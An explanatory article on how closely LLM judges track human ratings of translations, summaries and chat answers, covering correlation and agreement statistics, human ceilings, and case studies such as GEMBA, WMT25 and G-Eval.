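# How Well LLM Judges Track Human Judgments of Open-Ended Text

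## What an LLM judge is and how its match with human raters is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score a text or choose the better of two in place of a human rater. Researchers use LLM judges to compare translation systems, summarisers and chatbots, because paying people to read thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. The judges' scores are useful only to the extent that they track the scores people would have given. The evidence usually cited that they do so well comes from three 2023 studies, which covered translation, summaries and dialogue, and chat answers. Interpreting that evidence requires some statistics, because a judge can match people almost perfectly by one measure and fail badly by another.

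### Why open-ended text is hard to score

A short program can't mark translations, summaries, stories or chat answers the way it can mark a multiple-choice test, because they have too many acceptable forms to list in an answer key. The older method is to have a person write one good version, called the reference, and count how much of its wording the output shares.

BLEU, long the standard measure in machine translation, computes the share of the output's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the reference. It then lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, mostly computes the share of the reference's words and sequences that occur in the output.

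Suppose the reference is "the committee called off the meeting". The output "they cancelled the session" is correct, but only one of its four words matches. The output "the committee called the meeting" means the opposite, yet all five of its words and three of its four word pairs appear in the reference. Averaging over a test set reduces the effect of such errors but doesn't remove them. In a survey of the field, *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) note that BLEU and ROUGE mostly capture surface differences and often miss meaning. Many requests also have no sensible reference to compare against. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots for a travel blog post about Hawaii, among other things, and considered word overlap ineffective for that kind of task.

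### Three forms of judging

Li and colleagues write evaluation as a function, E = f(h, s, r), where h is the text being evaluated, s is its source (such as a foreign sentence, a news article or a user's question) and r is any reference. BLEU uses only h and r. For an LLM judge, f is the model together with its instructions, and it can use all three inputs or omit r.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three forms of LLM judging, including single-answer grading and pairwise comparison. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one text and scores it. A typical prompt supplies the source document and the generated text and asks for a number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added. Six chatbots make 15 pairs for every question, and a hundred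 make 4,950. Grading needs only one reading per text, but it may miss small differences that a side-by-side comparison would show, and grades are likely to shift more than comparative verdicts when the judge model changes. To check a grading judge against human votes, researchers convert its grades into comparisons by counting the answer with the higher grade as the winner.

Reference-guided grading adds a known correct answer to the judge's prompt, so it suits mathematical or factual questions. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models this way. Each model received a question, a generated answer and the correct answer, and scored the generated answer 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment with the correct one. A second prompt showed the two answers in the opposite order, and the final score was the average of the two scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

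A judging protocol consists of the judge model, the prompt, the criteria, the scale, any reference text, and the rule for combining scores. Changing any of these creates a different judge, which may agree with human raters more or less often.

### Correlation: do the scores rise and fall together?

Pearson's correlation is the most common statistic in this literature. Write xᵢ for the human score of text i, yᵢ for the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. Then

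r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the judge also gives above-average scores to the texts that people score above their own average, by proportionate amounts. The formula subtracts each rater's average first, so how harsh or lenient a rater is overall doesn't affect the result.

Suppose people score five texts 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and a judge scores each text two points higher, giving 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The human average is 4 and the judge's is 6. The distances from the average are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 in both lists, so the top of the fraction is 20, the bottom is √(20 × 20) = 20, and r = 1. The correlation is perfect even though the judge's score differs from the human score on every text.

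This does no harm when ranking texts or systems, but it does affect pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 5, people pass two of the five texts and the judge passes four. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics together, including the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the judge's grade and the human grade (2 points in the example above), and a separate check of whether judge and human agree on who passes. Han and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an invented judge that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its chance-corrected agreement with them is only 0.45.

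Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores. Where there are no ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

with n the number of texts and dᵢ the gap between a text's rank in the two lists. If people give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, Spearman's value is 1 and Pearson's is 0.89. Pearson's value is also sensitive to outliers, and a single extreme text can push a mediocre correlation close to 1.

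Kendall's correlation works on pairs. Go through every pair of texts, count the concordant ones (C), which judge and human put in the same order, and the discordant ones (D), which they put in opposite orders, and compute

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

The trouble is ties, and with LLM judges ties are everywhere. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined translation data from the 2022 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation conference. For English to German, human raters gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence, mostly because neither translation had any errors. A judge that used GPT-4 gave equal scores to about 70% of pairs. The variant that WMT used at the time, τ-b, adjusts the denominator for ties:

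τ-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tⱼ)]

where Tₕ counts pairs tied only in the human scores and Tⱼ pairs tied only in the judge's. It still gives a judge no credit for spotting that two texts are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues show this with six texts that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One judge gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one pair of the fifteen wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and invents six differences where people saw none. Their τ-b values are 0.78 and 0.77.

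Deutsch and colleagues propose instead using the share of pairs on which judge and human agree, with a tie as one of the possible answers. By this measure the two judges score 0.93 and 0.60, which seems right. The measure puts judges with finely graded scores at a disadvantage, since they almost never produce an exact tie, so Deutsch and colleagues also propose a procedure that finds the gap below which two scores should count as equal.

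Correlation is undefined when a judge gives every text in a group the same score, and in practice such groups drop out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues found that making one measure's scores coarser raised its correlation considerably, because many of the hard groups then had identical scores and dropped out.

### Agreement: do the verdicts coincide?

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person agree on a randomly chosen question. Random guessing would match the human verdict a third of the time when there are three options (first answer, second answer, tie) and half the time when ties are excluded, so an agreement rate means little unless the report says how ties were handled.

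Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement rate. Pₑ is the agreement rate expected if the two raters chose labels independently, with each using every label as often as they actually do. It is calculated by multiplying the proportions of items the two raters gave each label, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

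Suppose a judge and a person each label 200 texts "good" or "poor" and agree on 170 of them, a rate of 0.85. If each calls half the texts good, chance agreement Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each calls 80% of the texts good, Pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

| Use of labels | Both say good | Both say poor | They differ | Agreement rate | Pₑ | Kappa |
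|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 85 | 85 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80% good | 145 | 25 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The counts explain the difference. The judge catches 85 of the 100 texts that the person called poor when the split is even, but only 25 of 40 when it is lopsided. The judge is therefore much worse at finding poor texts in the lopsided case, which the agreement rate does not reflect.

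A widely used scale from 1977, which Han and colleagues also apply, labels a kappa of 0.70 "substantial" agreement and 0.53 "moderate". Its cut-offs are conventions based on opinion. On a five-point rating scale, plain kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5, so many researchers use a weighted version that penalises larger gaps more.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one category dominates. That interpretation may be too strong, because solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives a Pₑ of about 0.51, close to the 0.50 that two evenly used labels would produce. Unless the study used more than two categories, the gap is just the ordinary size of the chance correction.

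### Single texts and whole systems

The comparisons so far are between judge and human scores on single texts, known as the item level, or the segment level in translation research. But researchers often want to know which of two systems is better overall. At this system level, they average the judge's scores over all of a system's outputs, do the same with the human scores, and compare the averages.

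A judge's agreement with human raters can differ greatly between the two levels. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and LLM ratings of how language models behave. Across 300 individual samples, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and they rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models. The item-level correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 300 samples to widen the range of scores, and correlations tend to be higher when the texts differ more in quality.

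Item-level figures also depend on how the texts are grouped. Researchers can correlate all the scores in a single pool, or they can calculate a correlation for each source text across systems, or for each system across its outputs, and then average the results. Deutsch and colleagues note that WMT has used all three methods, so item-level correlations from different years may not measure the same thing.

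At the system level the most useful statistic is pairwise accuracy, which Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, proposed for translation measures. For each pair of systems, take the difference between their average human scores and the difference between their average judge scores, and check whether the two have the same sign:

pairwise accuracy = (system pairs with matching signs) / (all system pairs)

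The figure is how often a developer who trusted the automatic score would have picked the system that people prefer. A coin toss scores 50%. The scale of the scores doesn't affect the figure. Kocmi and colleagues needed this because several measures used different ranges of values for different languages.

Pairwise accuracy is less reliable when systems are nearly equal in quality. If people rate two systems almost the same, the human order is partly luck, and so is any match with it. Kocmi and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy both with and without such pairs. Over all 3,344 pairs in their collection, BLEU matched the human order 74.6% of the time, and COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, matched it 83.4% of the time. When they kept only the 1,717 pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, BLEU rose to 88.2% and COMET to 96.5%, although neither measure had changed.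 A pairwise accuracy above 90% may therefore reflect a good judge or an easy set of pairs, and readers need the details of the test to know which.

### The human ceiling

People disagree about open-ended text, which limits how well any judge can match their ratings. The human ceiling is the highest match that the raters' inconsistency allows.

The ceiling on a judge's Pearson correlation with a human panel is √R, where R is the panel's reliability. The derivation treats the panel's average score for a text as its true quality plus random error. R is the share of the variance in those averages that comes from quality. A perfect judge's scores equal the true quality, so their covariance with the panel's averages equals the variance of quality. Dividing by the two standard deviations leaves the standard deviation of quality over that of the averages, which is √R.

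More raters mean less error. If a single rater has reliability R₁, a panel of k raters has

Rₖ = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculates the ceiling on a judge's correlation with human ratings for SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries rated by humans. For relevance, a single expert has a reliability of 0.45 and a panel of three has 0.71, which puts the ceiling at 0.84. For consistency with the article, the ceiling is 0.98, so a correlation of 0.6 leaves much more room for improvement on consistency than on relevance. These ceilings may be somewhat too high because the experts could see one another's first-round scores when they rated a second time, which tends to make raters look more reliable than they are.

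Some papers use "ceiling" for a lower threshold, the match between one typical rater and the rest of the panel. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the speech of language learners. A single trained rater correlated with the average of all 80 at about 0.6, while the limit set by reliability was 0.99. An automatic scorer with a correlation of 0.8 would beat the typical rater but still be well below the reliability limit.

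Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can also make the judge look better than it is. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, which is twice the human rate, but it has only sided with the majority. Zheng and colleagues, who give this example, therefore also measured how often individual people agree with the majority verdict, which is the upper limit for any judge. On the opening questions of their chat benchmark, this rate was 90% with ties excluded and 81% with ties included.

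The same thing happens with rating scales. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of LLM judges for software tasks often score the judge against the median of a panel but score people against one another. The median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's ratings. They instead hold out each rater in turn and compare that person with the median of the others. Against this human baseline, the best judges from the original studies scored lower overall on three benchmarks, which covered code summaries, programmers' notes on their changes, and code readability.

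Agreement between human raters varies widely by task. He and colleagues report that nine students rating the readability of code reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23. Alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, corrected for chance, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The two statistics are not interchangeable, but the gap is too large for that to explain. If an LLM judge's ratings differ from the second panel's, disagreement among the human raters can't be the reason.

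### The dispute

Researchers disagree about what a good match with human raters proves. Zheng and colleagues hold that strong judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, and so can replace them where human ratings would cost too much. Others hold that a good match on one task, protocol or panel of raters is weak evidence of a good match on another. Narayanan found that one judge's scores for the SummEval summaries correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers.

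## The case from translation, Kocmi and Federmann (2023)

Every year WMT publishes machine translations from competing systems together with human ratings, so researchers can compare a new automatic measure with established ones on the same texts. In early 2023, Kocmi and Federmann of Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT models as judges this way. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), they found that GPT-4 matched the human order of translation systems more often than any measure from the 2022 round, even though they gave it no examples of rated translations.

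### How GEMBA works

The method, GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment), scores one segment at a time, usually a sentence. A program fills a template with the names of the two languages, the source segment, the translation and, in one of two modes, a human reference. It sends each prompt to the model as a separate request with no worked examples (zero-shot prompting). The model replies with a score, and a translation system's overall score is the average of its segment scores.

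Kocmi and Federmann wrote four templates. In the main one, DA (direct assessment), the model gives a score from 0 to 100, and the prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, "no meaning preserved" and "perfect meaning and grammar". SQM (scalar quality metrics) uses the same range but also describes two intermediate levels. In the stars template, the model awards one to five stars. In the classes template, it picks one of five labels, from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect translation", which the program converts to a number from 0 to 4. Each template has versions with and without a reference, for a total of eight prompts.

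When a reply wasn't a usable score, the program repeated the request with more randomness until it got a valid answer. GPT-4 needed no repeats on any prompt for which Kocmi and Federmann kept a count. The older Curie, a version of GPT-3, failed on 95,131 of 106,758 segments with one of the SQM prompts, and the still smaller Ada gave replies such as "This sentence does not have a score." Of the nine models tested, only GPT-3.5 and its successors did clearly better than guessing.

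### The human standard

The test data came from WMT22, the 2022 round of WMT. The texts were news, social media, conversation and e-commerce, translated from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. The 54 sets of translations, a few of them by people, contained 106,758 segments in all.

The human scores came from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a rater marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. Freitag, Rei and colleagues collected the ratings for *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (2022). They counted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled to mark. A translation with one serious mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a missing comma would score 7.1, and lower is better. They preferred MQM to WMT's older procedure,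 in which raters gave a single overall score, because those scores had ranked human translations below machine output.

Eleven professional translators marked the German translations and the translations from Chinese, and four professional annotators marked the Russian ones. All of them could read the surrounding document, which GEMBA couldn't. Only one person marked each segment, so the human scores depend a good deal on individual judgment, and Kocmi and Federmann point out that noise in the human labels makes 100% accuracy impossible. Many systems also scored so close together that their order in the human ranking is partly luck. Five of the 14 machine systems translating into German averaged between 0.96 and 1.11 penalty points per segment, and two of those differed by only 0.01.

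### Ranking whole systems

The table gives pairwise accuracy (the share of system pairs that a measure ranks in the same order as humans do) and Kendall's τ-b for single segments. The GPT-4 rows use the DA template.

| Measure | Reference shown | Pairwise accuracy | τ-b, English–German | τ-b, English–Russian | τ-b, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 89.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
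| GPT-4 | no | 87.6% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| MetricX XXL | yes | 85.0% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 83.9% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 78.8% | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| BLEU | yes | 70.8% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

MetricX XXL, which had won the 2022 round, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings, like COMET. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a later version was trained on WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2023, first on overall scores given mostly by non-experts and then with MQM scores added. Kocmi and Federmann did not train GPT-4 on human ratings, but it did better than MetricX XXL at the system level.

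The size of GPT-4's lead is less certain, because Kocmi and Federmann don't give the number of system pairs behind their percentages. Freitag and colleagues list human scores for 14 machine systems into German, 14 from Chinese and 15 into Russian, which would make 91 + 91 + 105 = 287 pairs. But no whole number of pairs out of 287 gives the 89.8% reported for GPT-4 with a reference. All the published percentages fit 274 pairs, the total if one German or Chinese system is left out. If that total is right, GPT-4 got 246 pairs right with a reference and 240 without, compared with 233 for MetricX and 194 for BLEU.

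So GPT-4's lead over MetricX is probably about 13 pairs. In a group of 14 systems, each system appears in 13 pairs, so a measure can lose that many by badly misplacing just one system. Freitag and colleagues had already noticed that pairwise accuracy separates measures poorly when there are only three language pairs. The year before, eight measures had shared first place because the differences between them weren't significant. GPT-4's leads of 52 pairs over BLEU and 24 pairs over COMETKiwi, the best earlier measure that works without a reference, are much safer.

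Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results could also have inflated GPT-4's score, but it doesn't explain the lead over MetricX, because all eight GPT-4 prompts scored above MetricX's 85.0%. The eight scores are weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, since all the prompts were tested on the same systems and human ratings.

### Scoring single segments

GPT-4 had no such lead on single segments. With the DA template and a reference, its τ-b values ranged from 0.36 to 0.38, while MetricX's ranged from 0.36 to 0.43.

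Kocmi and Federmann suspect that ties are part of the reason. GPT-4 used very few of the available scores. With the reference-based DA prompt, 53.3% of its scores were exactly 95, another 21.3% were 90 and 8.6% were 100. (The paper's text lists 80 instead of 90 among the three most common scores, but its frequency table puts 80 at only 6.3%.) If GPT-4 had assigned scores at random in these proportions, about a third of all pairs would have tied. Translations of the same sentence are often similar in quality, so their scores probably tie even more often.

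Ties can lower a judge's τ-b. Suppose people prefer one translation in each of 100 pairs. A judge that also picks one in every pair and gets 70 right has a τ-b of (70 − 30)/100 = 0.40. Another judge ties on 50 pairs and gets 35 of the other 50 right. It is also right 70% of the time when it expresses a preference, but its τ-b is (35 − 15)/√(50 × 100) ≈ 0.28.

Average scores still distinguish systems despite this coarseness. When GPT-4 scored translations without a reference, 60.6% of its scores were 95, yet no two systems had the same average, because better systems receive high scores more often. Averaging over many segments also cancels much of the error in individual scores.

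The choice of template also accounts for some of the weakness. With SQM and a reference, GPT-4 reached 0.38 for English–German, the highest of any measure compared. With SQM and no reference, it reached 0.43 for English–Russian, again the highest, and 0.42 for Chinese–English, just behind COMET-22. This suggests that GPT-4 could match the best trained measures on single segments, given the right prompt. However, none of the measures did very well, since a τ-b of 0.4 leaves many pairs of translations in the wrong order or undecided.

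### How far the template mattered

Pairwise accuracy in ranking systems varied little across the eight prompts for GPT-4 but varied widely for GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model of the time.

| Template | GPT-4, with reference | GPT-4, without | GPT-3.5-turbo, with reference | GPT-3.5-turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 89.8% | 87.6% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| SQM | 88.7% | 89.1% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
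| Stars | 91.2% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 84.3% |
| Classes | 89.1% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 62.0% |

Kocmi and Federmann call DA, their least constrained template, the best performer. In their full results, GPT-4 did slightly better with the stars template and a reference, and with the classes template and no reference. The difference is four pairs, which is too few to justify choosing one template over another.

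Without a reference, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 87.6% with the SQM prompt, better than MetricX, to 62.0% with the classes prompt, not far above chance. Its τ-b values with classes were between −0.01 and 0.03, so its labels for single segments were almost useless as a measure of quality. The same prompt gave GPT-4 one of its two best results. A prompt that works with one model may therefore fail with another, which is one reason to check each new combination of prompt and model against human ratings.

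### The limits that Kocmi and Federmann set

Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA on three language pairs, all with plenty of written text to learn from, and expected it to do worse in languages with less. They claimed the best performance only for ranking translation systems, and wanted more analysis before GEMBA became the main tool for judging translation quality.

Kocmi and Federmann also couldn't prove that GPT-4 had never seen the test set. OpenAI said the model's training data ended in September 2021, and WMT released the test set in December 2022. The first good results, with an earlier model, came in early February 2023. That left little time for the test set to get into the training data, and they thought it unlikely that it had.

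### WMT25: strong on systems, weak on segments

The 2025 round of WMT was a harder test. The organisers chose source texts that were difficult to translate, and the texts were long, often whole paragraphs. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 automatic measures on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each pair.

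The human scores for 14 of the language pairs came from a newer procedure, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark errors as major or minor without naming their type, then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. The other two pairs used MQM.

The organisers gave twelve off-the-shelf LLMs the same plain prompt, without reference translations. Other entrants built more elaborate judges, including GEMBA-v2, an update of the 2023 method that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and TASER, which used OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table averages results over the 14 language pairs that had references. Its system-level figure is a refined pairwise accuracy, which gives more credit when the judge's scores and the human scores provide similar certainty about which system is better. The segment-level figure, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed, is the share of pairs, including ties, on which the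 judge and human agree.

| Measure | Reference shown | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, plain prompt | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Sentinel-cand, sees only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

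The 2023 finding held up at the system level, where GPT-4.1 and TASER tied for first. At the segment level, GPT-4.1 ranked 18th. The top three were YiSi-1, which compares the meanings of words in the output and the reference; chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters; and BERTScore, which works much like YiSi-1. This surprised Lavie and colleagues because such measures had done badly in recent years. They suggest difficult texts, longer segments, fewer segments and a wider range of languages as possible causes, without settling on one.

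The summary that LLMs are worse than older measures on single segments needs some care, because YiSi-1 had a reference and GPT-4.1 did not. With a reference, TASER's segment-level figure rose from 0.499 to 0.549, close to YiSi-1's 0.558. The prompt also seems to have mattered, since GEMBA-v2, on a smaller model, scored 0.044 higher than GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt. TASER had the highest segment-level figure, 0.528, on the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai.

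Sentinel-cand's result is a reason for caution about the segment-level figures. It scores a translation without seeing the source or a reference, so it can't measure whether the meaning is right. Lavie and colleagues included it to detect tests that a measure can pass on superficial clues. It got 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1. The published results don't show whether GPT-4.1 was adding very little on single segments or this test rewards something other than accurate translation.

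Some developers tune their translation systems to score well on COMET and similar trained measures, which makes those measures overrate the systems. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, the system-level figure for COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the figure for GPT-4.1 fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.840. GPT-4.1 was still well ahead, so LLM judges did have a system-level advantage in 2025, but this tuning accounted for part of it.

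### A newer test that favours LLM judges

A September 2026 test found LLM judges ahead on single segments too. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) needed a dependable judge to develop the translation model from the AI company Cohere that they present in *North Small Translate*. They compared several measures with human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages, using the same kind of segment-level agreement as WMT25. GEMBA-ESA, a descendant of the original method with a prompt modelled on ESA, agreed with people on 50.6% of pairs when run on GPT-5.4. Scoring fluency and accuracy separately and averaging the two raised this to 51.0%. The trained measure xCOMET reached 44.9%, and spBLEU, which is BLEU computed on fragments of words, reached 43.7%.

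The Cohere team presents this as confirmation of WMT25, but it confirms only the system-level result. At the segment level, the order reversed. spBLEU was 6.2 points ahead of GPT-4.1 at WMT25 and 6.9 points behind GPT-5.4 in Cohere's test. The newer model may explain the change, but so may different texts, references or raters. Outsiders can't check because Cohere's ratings are internal. Cohere's comparison also leaves out YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, the three measures that ranked highest at the segment level in 2025.

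Cohere's training offers a small piece of evidence on the limit Kocmi and Federmann expected in 2023. At one stage, the company trained its model to raise the scores an LLM judge gave it. Translations into a few less-resourced languages got worse, which the team blamed on the judge's weakness in those languages.

### Wrong dialects and minor errors

The clearest failures at WMT25 involved translations in the wrong language variety. Many systems that were supposed to translate into Egyptian Arabic produced Modern Standard Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each measure identified translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of bad translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were bad. For Egyptian Arabic, a second human rater scored 98%, GPT-4.1 84% and Claude 4 77%. A baseline that doesn't use the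 translation scored 76%, because so many translations were bad that flagging every one works fairly well.

In October 2026, Federmann and two colleagues at Apple returned to the question in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026). Using the WMT25 ratings among others, they estimated that 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Human raters gave these translations zero, as instructed. Four LLM judges had the same instruction in their prompts but consistently gave them high scores, because the translations were otherwise accurate. For this language pair, Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.90 between human raters but negative between judges and humans, which means that judges and humans disagreed more than they would by chance.

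Almaghout and colleagues compared the judges with human raters in 44 combinations of language pair and text type. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the human raters significantly more than they agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly less in 20. The difference wasn't significant in the other 16. This is a stricter test than WMT25's rankings, because alpha, the agreement measure, also falls when a judge puts translations in the right order but scores them all too generously.

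The judges had particular trouble with minor errors. On WMT23 data annotated with MQM, two human raters agreed with each other on minor errors with an F1 of 0.33, while the four judges agreed with the human annotations with an F1 of 0.12 to 0.17. On major errors, the F1 between the human raters was 0.45, and the best judges reached 0.43. The trouble with minor errors could matter more as translation improves, because good systems differ mainly in their minor errors.

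Almaghout and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not yet a reliable substitute for human raters. But agreement among the human raters also fell below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, in nearly all language pairs and types of text. When people hardly agree with each other, exceeding their agreement doesn't show that an LLM judge can replace them. Stronger models than the four tested were also available by then.

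### Better prompts and expert raters

Stronger models and better prompts do narrow the gap. For *Beyond Prompts*, an October 2026 study from the Russian company Yandex, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues paid professional linguists to mark 600 English–Russian translations, two for each of 300 source texts. Three linguists marked every translation. The researchers used two of them as the standard, treated the third like any other judge, and measured how often each judge picked the better translation of a pair.

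| Judge | Better translation picked | F1 for marking errors |
|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 75.3% | 45.5 |
| GEMBA-MQM, GPT-5.4 | 58.7% | 31.3 |
| New prompt, GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 48.7 |
| New prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 47.9 |
| Original WMT annotators | 42.7% | 20.6 |

GEMBA-MQM also builds on the 2023 method. It gives the model a few worked examples and asks it to list errors in the style of MQM instead of giving only a score. Popov and colleagues tested a newer prompt with short instructions and two examples that several experts had marked together. With GPT-5.4, this prompt picked the better translation 8.3 percentage points more often than GEMBA-MQM did with the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it came within a point of the third expert. The quality of the examples mattered. When Popov and colleagues used examples from WMT's own annotations instead, the model marked errors less accurately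 than it did with no examples.

The bottom row may help explain the puzzle of WMT25. The annotators who had rated these translations for WMT marked only 12.3% of the errors that the experts marked. With so few errors marked, many pairs probably tied, which would help explain why these annotators agreed with the experts less often than GEMBA-MQM did. WMT25's segment-level table treats ratings of this kind as correct, so a judge loses points for noticing errors the annotators missed. Some of the LLMs' apparent weakness on single segments may therefore come from the ratings. Popov and colleagues studied only one language pair in this depth, and the idea would need testing on others.

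For 10,000 segments, Popov and colleagues estimate that one pass by a professional expert costs about $48,920, while the new prompt costs $85 with GPT-5.4 or $385 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested the prompt with GPT-5.4 on existing ratings for five other language pairs, where the model picked the better translation about as often as a second human annotator did. For English–Chinese, both did so only about 40% of the time.

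## The case from summaries and dialogue, Liu et al. (2023)

People usually rate summaries and chat replies on several criteria, because an accurate summary can still miss the main points or read badly, and a true reply can still be dull. In March 2023, a few weeks after GEMBA, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed a protocol for judging both kinds of text. With GPT-4 as the judge, it tracked human ratings of summaries better than any earlier measure in the comparison, though the average correlation was only about 0.5.

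### How G-Eval turns criteria into a score

G-Eval rates one text on one criterion at a time. The prompt starts with a short description of the task and a definition of the criterion. For coherence, the definition sets a scale of 1 to 5 and requires a summary to "build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information".

The model itself wrote the next part of the prompt. Liu and colleagues ended the description with the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continued with a numbered list, which then became a fixed part of the prompt. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. Nobody seems to have edited the lists much, since the one for rating how engaging a chat reply is includes an instruction to explain the rating briefly, although the form at the end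 of the same prompt allows only a score.

After the steps, the prompt gives the article, the summary and a form with the criterion's name and a blank for the score. Liu and colleagues found two problems with using that score directly. One rating, such as 3, often dominated, and the model gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. GEMBA had the same problem, with many scores of 95.

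Their solution uses the fact that a language model computes a probability for every possible continuation before it writes one. If s₁ to sₙ are the permitted ratings and p(sᵢ) is the probability of each, then

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

GPT-4 didn't give users these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked for 20 replies to each prompt and used the share of replies with each rating as an estimate. Suppose GPT-4 rates a summary 2 once, 3 fourteen times and 4 five times. The estimated probabilities are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25, and the score is

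0.05 × 2 + 0.70 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.20

Another summary gets a rating of 2 six times, 3 thirteen times and 4 once, for an average score of 2.75. Both summaries get 3 most often, so keeping only the most common rating would give them the same score.

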